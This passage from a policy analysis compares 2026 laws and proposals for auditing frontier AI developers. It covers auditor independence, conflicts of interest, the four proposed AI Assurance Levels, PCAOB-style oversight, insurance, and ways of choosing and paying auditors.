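The Illinois act penalizes only developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor who does poor work or lies in a report faces no penalty under the act. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so an auditor's report of a serious deviation could help the Attorney General build a case. That gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor who misses deviations. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, but admitting a violation could cost much more in lost customers or private lawsuits under other laws.

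Under AB 1405, California's agency may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint. It can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. If an accountant is involved, the Board of Accountancy investigates. The bill does not provide for routine inspections.

Few people are likely to complain about a lenient audit report. The company that received it has no reason to, and outsiders may never see it. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, and AB 1405 sensibly protects them. An audit firm may not stop employees from reporting violations to the state or retaliate against those who do. With a protected channel, a regulator might have learned of the TÜV SÜD engineers' doubts before the Brumadinho dam collapsed, if anyone had been willing to use it.

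CAISI would have much stronger powers under the federal draft. It could demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, much as PCAOB inspectors read working papers. It could also order an extra audit to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. The extra audit resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, but the draft does not require a different IVO to do it, and a firm that repeated its own work would be unlikely to contradict itself.

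The draft would shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO would not be liable to them for carelessly skipping a basic check. Such a rule would have made it much easier for TÜV Rheinland to defend itself against the women with PIP implants.

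The draft goes further than it needs to, because a cap on damages for negligence would also protect IVOs from ruin. Without any liability for negligence, almost all the pressure on an IVO would have to come from CAISI's willingness to revoke licences.

### An auditor that designed the controls it checks

Suppose an audit firm earns $10 million a year, and one frontier developer pays $6 million of that, $1 million for the audit and $5 million for consulting. Last year the firm helped design the developer's system for reporting safety incidents, which it is now due to audit.

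| Text | Does the design work bar the firm? | Does earning 60% of its revenue from the developer bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Not expressly | Probably not |
| AB 1405, for most auditors | Yes | Probably, because most of the money is for consulting |
| AB 1405, for accountants | Depends on the profession's own rules | Depends on the profession's own rules |
| SB 813 | Depends on criteria due by January 2028 | Depends on the same criteria |
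| Federal draft | Depends on regulations | Probably, but regulations would decide |
| White House accord | No rule, on Desai's account | No rule, on Desai's account |

In Illinois the answer depends on what "financial interest" means. Most readers would take it to mean shares or loans. The firm has an interest in keeping the developer happy, but the act lets developers pay for an auditor's services and sets no limit on the amount. The Attorney General could argue that the audit was not "independent", or that generally accepted auditing standards prevent auditors from checking their own work. This argument is reasonable, but a court would have to decide whether it succeeds.

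Disclosure might not help much either. The Illinois report must explain the firm's procedures for managing conflicts and list the conflicts of the people on the audit, but it does not have to state how much of the firm's income comes from the developer.

AB 1405 prohibits the firm from auditing a control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. The ban has no time limit, so it would apply even if the design work were ten years old. The developer could try to avoid the ban by leaving the incident system out of the audit. The firm would then have to pass the general test of independence, and the $5 million in consulting would count against it. If all $6 million were audit fees, the outcome would be less certain, because under the law reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a disqualifying interest.

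Under SB 813, the agency could reasonably refuse to designate the firm as an IVO. The firm could still work without that status, because no California company has to hire an IVO. AB 1405 would still apply to its audits of compliance with state law, but a voluntary assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities might fall outside both bills.

A firm that depends on one developer for most of its income would find it hard to meet the federal test of independence from the industry. But neither the federal draft nor the state laws set a limit on the percentage of income that can come from one client. For comparison, the international ethics code for accountants normally requires a firm to give up a listed audit client that has supplied more than 15% of its fees for five years in a row.

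The developer in this example does not need to tie a payment to the audit's result, because both sides know that the $5 million consulting contract is up for renewal. Arthur Andersen was in much the same position with Enron. Of the texts compared here, only AB 1405 would clearly have barred Andersen from auditing arrangements it had helped create, and only if Andersen was not exempt as an accounting firm.

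### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, partly because it demanded too little of auditors. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that auditors should be certified professionals who follow clear standards, protect confidential information and face legal consequences for misconduct. They called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

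The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported both California bills, agreed that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, but concluded that the state should therefore start building them. The committee's staff also took the letter as evidence that California first needed a framework for deciding who may audit.

The enacted AB 1405 meets some of the Chamber's demands, with rules on independence and competence and a way to remove auditors for misconduct. It has no certification requirement and no duty of confidentiality, although earlier versions restricted what auditors could disclose. Contracts will usually cover confidentiality, and the agency may adopt further standards of professional conduct. The Chamber was right that a register of unexamined auditors provides little assurance, but that is a better reason to examine auditors than to have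 no register.

The Chamber objected that the small state commission proposed in an earlier version of SB 813 could not know enough to oversee standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. Legislators dropped the commission. The agency must now draw on existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This adds expertise, but it also lets future auditees help shape the criteria for their auditors. Large platforms have a comparable influence over their audits under the Digital Services Act.

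Registration fees might also drive small auditors away. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole amount, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might stop auditing AI. The enacted law caps total fees at the programme's reasonable cost but does not require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could subsidise small auditors. The final version of the registry may also cost a different amount to run.

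TechNet, a trade association, warned that states were creating a patchwork of incompatible rules, citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. SB 813 addresses this by directing the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits prepared for similar requirements. The objection is also weaker against a voluntary scheme, which developers can ignore, than it would be against mandatory audits if several states followed Illinois and each required a slightly different report.

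Illinois allows a developer to follow a federal rule instead of the state's own act only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. The White House accord would probably not qualify if it defines assessors as loosely as Desai describes.

The federal draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but let them regulate models after deployment. Courts would probably have to decide which parts of the Illinois audit requirement survive, because it covers both the internal use of unreleased models and the reports that accompany a release. California's registry would be more likely to survive intact because it regulates auditors. The federal audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The first audit would be due within a year and the rest every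 six months, so each developer would undergo only four or five.

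## Proposals for auditing frontier developers and for paying the auditors differently

Most of the laws and proposals of 2026 let a developer choose its own auditor, and few specify how deep an audit must go. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, makes detailed proposals about depth but only tentative ones about how to pay auditors. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, led the work with more than 40 co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

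### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that people who rely on audit reports can distinguish between audits that differ in length and access. An auditor who spends three weeks sending questions to a finished model and one who spends two years inside the company could both report that they found nothing seriously wrong.

| Level | Time | Access | Conclusion it permits | What it can miss |
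|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The tests used found no glaring problem in this system | Gaps between policy and practice; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the models' internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
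| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

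Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above a set limit. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on one model and reads the policy, but relies on the developer's account of how it treats other models. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, reads the release checklists, asks staff what happened in practice, and confirms that customers are using the same model the auditor tested.

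At AAL-3, the auditor watches release decisions as the developer makes them. It also accounts for how the company uses its computing power, which would reveal a large untested model. An AAL-4 auditor assumes the developer may be forging its records, so it inspects the hardware and offers rewards to anyone who reports hidden computing power.

TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP would have rated AAL-1 at best, because its auditors relied on what the company chose to show them.

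An AAL measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the developer. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer has poor safeguards or faithfully follows a weak policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier audits yet, and until there are, a high AAL is less informative than it sounds.

Two of its rules would fix weaknesses in existing certificates. An audit conclusion would lapse when the developer materially changed the model or safeguards it was based on, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can outlast several models. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the developer.

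The paper loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough for the Illinois act to cover. Staff are scarcer than money, as only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models when the paper came out.

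It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might be practical during 2027 if investment began soon. The evaluations of late 2026 don't match these levels exactly. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system, a length typical of AAL-1, but they read internal code and interviewed staff, as an AAL-2 auditor would. A developer could advertise such a review as AAL-2 unless auditors graded each engagement by its weakest element.

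### Who would be fit to audit

The proposed independence rules become stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest. An AAL-2 auditor must also observe cooling-off periods, publish its terms of engagement and avoid depending on one client for its income. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. The auditor's pay may never depend on the audit's result, and a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the developer.

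The paper makes several concessions to the shortage of experts. Specialists on the team may own shares in the developer if they disclose them. Someone who recently left the developer may work on a narrow technical part of the audit. The limit on income from one client may have to be higher than the 10% or 15% common in other fields, because there are few frontier developers. Each concession is reasonable, but together they would permit an audit in which the leader was independent but the developer's former employees did most of the technical work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, as the paper suggests, would at least make one independent person answerable for them.

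Few organisations have all the expertise an audit needs. Brundage suggested to Fortune that a team could combine people from an accounting firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety non-profit and a university (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity.

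Several of the paper's rules on independence rely on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce. Evaluators have therefore helped write the rules on their own independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Forum members could close those gaps with stricter wording, but that would not solve another problem Bak-Coleman raises, which is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

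The paper calls for progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026, but recommends none because the evidence is thin. It requires outside payment only at AAL-3 and above, which it describes as very difficult to reach today. Waiting until AAL-3 makes little sense, because Gujarat's pooled fees needed no new technology, and a developer could pay an AAL-1 auditor through a common fund now.

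### An auditor of the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. It could fine auditors for serious violations or refer them for prosecution. A government would have final approval of its standards. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

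One suggested way to inspect audits is to have a separate auditor repeat them with the same access. This would be a stronger check than reading the first auditor's files, which can be fabricated, as BF Borgers showed. It would also be expensive. If ten AAL-2 audits a year cost $1 million each, repeating two at random would cost another $2 million, though the possibility of a repeat could deter poor work on all ten.

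The paper proposes that several governments appoint and remove board members, and that many of the board's seats go to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. The SEC replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board within months, which supports spreading the power of appointment. But an international board would still need national laws to enforce its fines, and a government that disliked the board's decisions could repeal those laws. The paper acknowledges that such laws will take time and expresses hope that customers, investors and insurers will press for good audits in the meantime.

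### What the authors stand to gain

Brundage co-founded and runs AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier audits. He writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make them "effective and universal". AVERI does not intend to carry out audits itself, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Its donors included staff below executive level at frontier developers and two organisations with an interest in its conclusions: Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, and AIUC, which insures AI agents.

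The paper's co-authors also included people from Fathom and AIUC, and employees of several evaluators that would probably gain work if audits became compulsory. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, one of the AIUC co-authors, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The auditing paper's first recommendation is that companies, donors and insurers fund research on audit quality, which is close to AVERI's own work.

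These interests are a reason for caution where the paper favours its authors' own fields, as when it calls insurers "natural principals" for auditors. But such ties don't make the arguments wrong, and few people without them know enough to design an audit of a frontier developer. The paper lists its contributors' affiliations and states that not all contributors endorse every claim.

### Other ways to choose and pay

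The main alternatives differ in who appoints the auditor, who funds the audit, and what happens if the auditor misses a serious fault.

| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What an auditor risks by missing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | The developer | The developer or donors | Its accreditation, once an oversight body exists |
| Public auditors | The government | Taxpayers and industry fees | Its reputation |
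| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a list | The developer | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer that the developer chooses | The developer, through premiums | The insurer pays claims up to the policy limit |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that join, through fees | Its accreditation |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer | Possibly government or a common fund | Its licence, if licensing is adopted |

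### Public auditors

A government can audit developers with its own staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine kinds of audit, mostly American, including those of airliners, medical software, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. They found that public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, and also where a few companies dominated the market.

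Frontier AI fits this description well. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access.

The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the division improves safety. It also counts aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, although the FAA delegated much of the approval of Boeing's designs to the company's own engineers.

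Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditor in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, and AI companies can outbid governments for them. This obstacle is serious but can be overcome. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which made it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. If 300 American auditors cost $400,000 each per year, including overheads, the total would be $120 million, or about a third of the PCAOB's 2026 budget.

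Higher salaries would not protect a public auditor from political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A government may also not want its auditor to find problems if it buys the developer's models or wants its companies to beat foreign rivals. Stein and colleagues' mixed system would offer some protection, because private auditors could contradict a public one as long as the government did not control what they published.

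### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety goals and license private regulators to pursue them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* groups this with Dean Ball's "private governance" and the model legislation that Fathom drew from it. Supporters argue that legislators know too little about frontier models to write good rules, and that fixed rules would soon become outdated. They expect private regulators to know the technology better, and competition to push those regulators to find better methods.

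This is the thinking behind the independent verification organisations (IVOs) in several American bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, succeeded the House discussion draft in July and would also require the largest frontier developers to hire IVOs. Connecticut has already passed a law that lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot programme.

AI Frontiers objects that a regulator chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. Competition made garages slightly more lenient in New York's car emissions tests, which supports this objection. Supporters of private regulators can reply that garages were judged by their customers, whereas the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the safety goals.

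Revoking regulators' licences is a weak threat when the goal is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while a strict one has five clients with a 0.1% chance each. The strict regulator has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the lenient one has about a 60% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give the government only weak evidence that a regulator was strict.

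The government could repeat some audits or plant flaws for the regulators to find. It would then need many of the experts that this model was supposed to let it avoid hiring. Supervising a few regulators takes fewer people than regulating hundreds of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the reduction in staff could be small.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes that developers carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurer has its own capital at stake when it judges their risks. The insurer, or an auditor working for it, would examine the developer before setting a premium. If the examination was careless, the insurer would charge too little and lose money on claims. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the resulting losses, whereas a lenient auditor collects a fee and usually bears none.

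Insurers have little to base premiums on. There are few past claims, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models or whether the promised controls exist. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. An AI insurer could avoid the same verification problem by making an AAL-2 audit a condition of cover. The audits would help more with pricing common harms than with pricing catastrophes, for which there are no past claims to learn from.

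Even an insurer that knew the risk exactly would care only about the part it might have to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and the developer's insurance policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance would save society an average of $500 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to offer a discount large enough to pay for it.

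A larger shared policy would narrow this gap. If all the developers had to cover the first $20 billion together, the same safeguard would save the pool $100 million a year and would be well worth buying. American nuclear operators already share the cost of large accidents this way. A pool would also give each developer a financial reason to want strict audits of the others. Victims or the government would still bear any losses above the pool's limit, and no payment could compensate people for the worst catastrophes. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore predicts that insurance will work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

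### Clearinghouses and common funds

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Of all these proposals, it is the closest to the Gujarat scheme, because the company under audit would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. But developers would opt in to the fees, so the least careful ones could stay out.

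Congress could instead make the fee compulsory, as it did for the PCAOB. It could also let government agencies buy AI only from developers that had joined, much as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends requiring audits in government purchasing. Neither measure would increase the number of qualified auditors, and assigning auditors to developers protects independence less when there are only a few.

Anthropic released a framework for regulating advanced AI in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the framework would require developers to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed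 with the developer's main claims.

Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including criticism of how the developer behaved during the review. These terms are better than those Transluce accepted at OpenAI, which rule out publishing results on models used only internally. Anthropic also suggests that the government set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and either fund them or arrange pooled funding.

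Anthropic's support for outside funding is notable because it would be one of the companies under review, though developers might prefer a licensed evaluator to a government inspector. The framework lets the developer choose its evaluator, so an evaluator paid from a common fund would still need developers to choose it. Anthropic could fix this by having whoever runs the fund appoint the evaluators too.

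### What the proposals leave out

How auditors are paid is only one part of designing a good auditing system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

An AAL-1 audit is the most likely to overlook a major source of risk, because it covers one system and reveals little about how the company uses its other models internally. Anthropic's evaluator starts from the developer's own risk report and might not think to ask about a danger the report leaves out. An insurer has no financial reason to investigate anything its policy excludes.

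Anthropic's framework also leaves out many everyday harms. The accompanying essay by its chief executive calls for tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research. None of these covers a hiring tool that marks down disabled applicants or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes addiction and self-harm but excludes specialised systems such as most hiring tools. Insurance could address these everyday harms better, since insurers have more experience with frequent, moderate losses, but only if the people harmed can sue successfully.

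Licensed private regulators carry the greatest risk of protecting companies at the public's expense. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents "legal clarity" as a reward for developers that opt in. In Connecticut, an IVO's certificate will help a company in court but won't fully shield it from liability. The more legal protection a certificate provides, the more a developer will pay for a lenient one, even if no customer believes it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits. Such a shield would also undermine compulsory insurance, because an insurer has little reason to examine a developer that nobody can sue.
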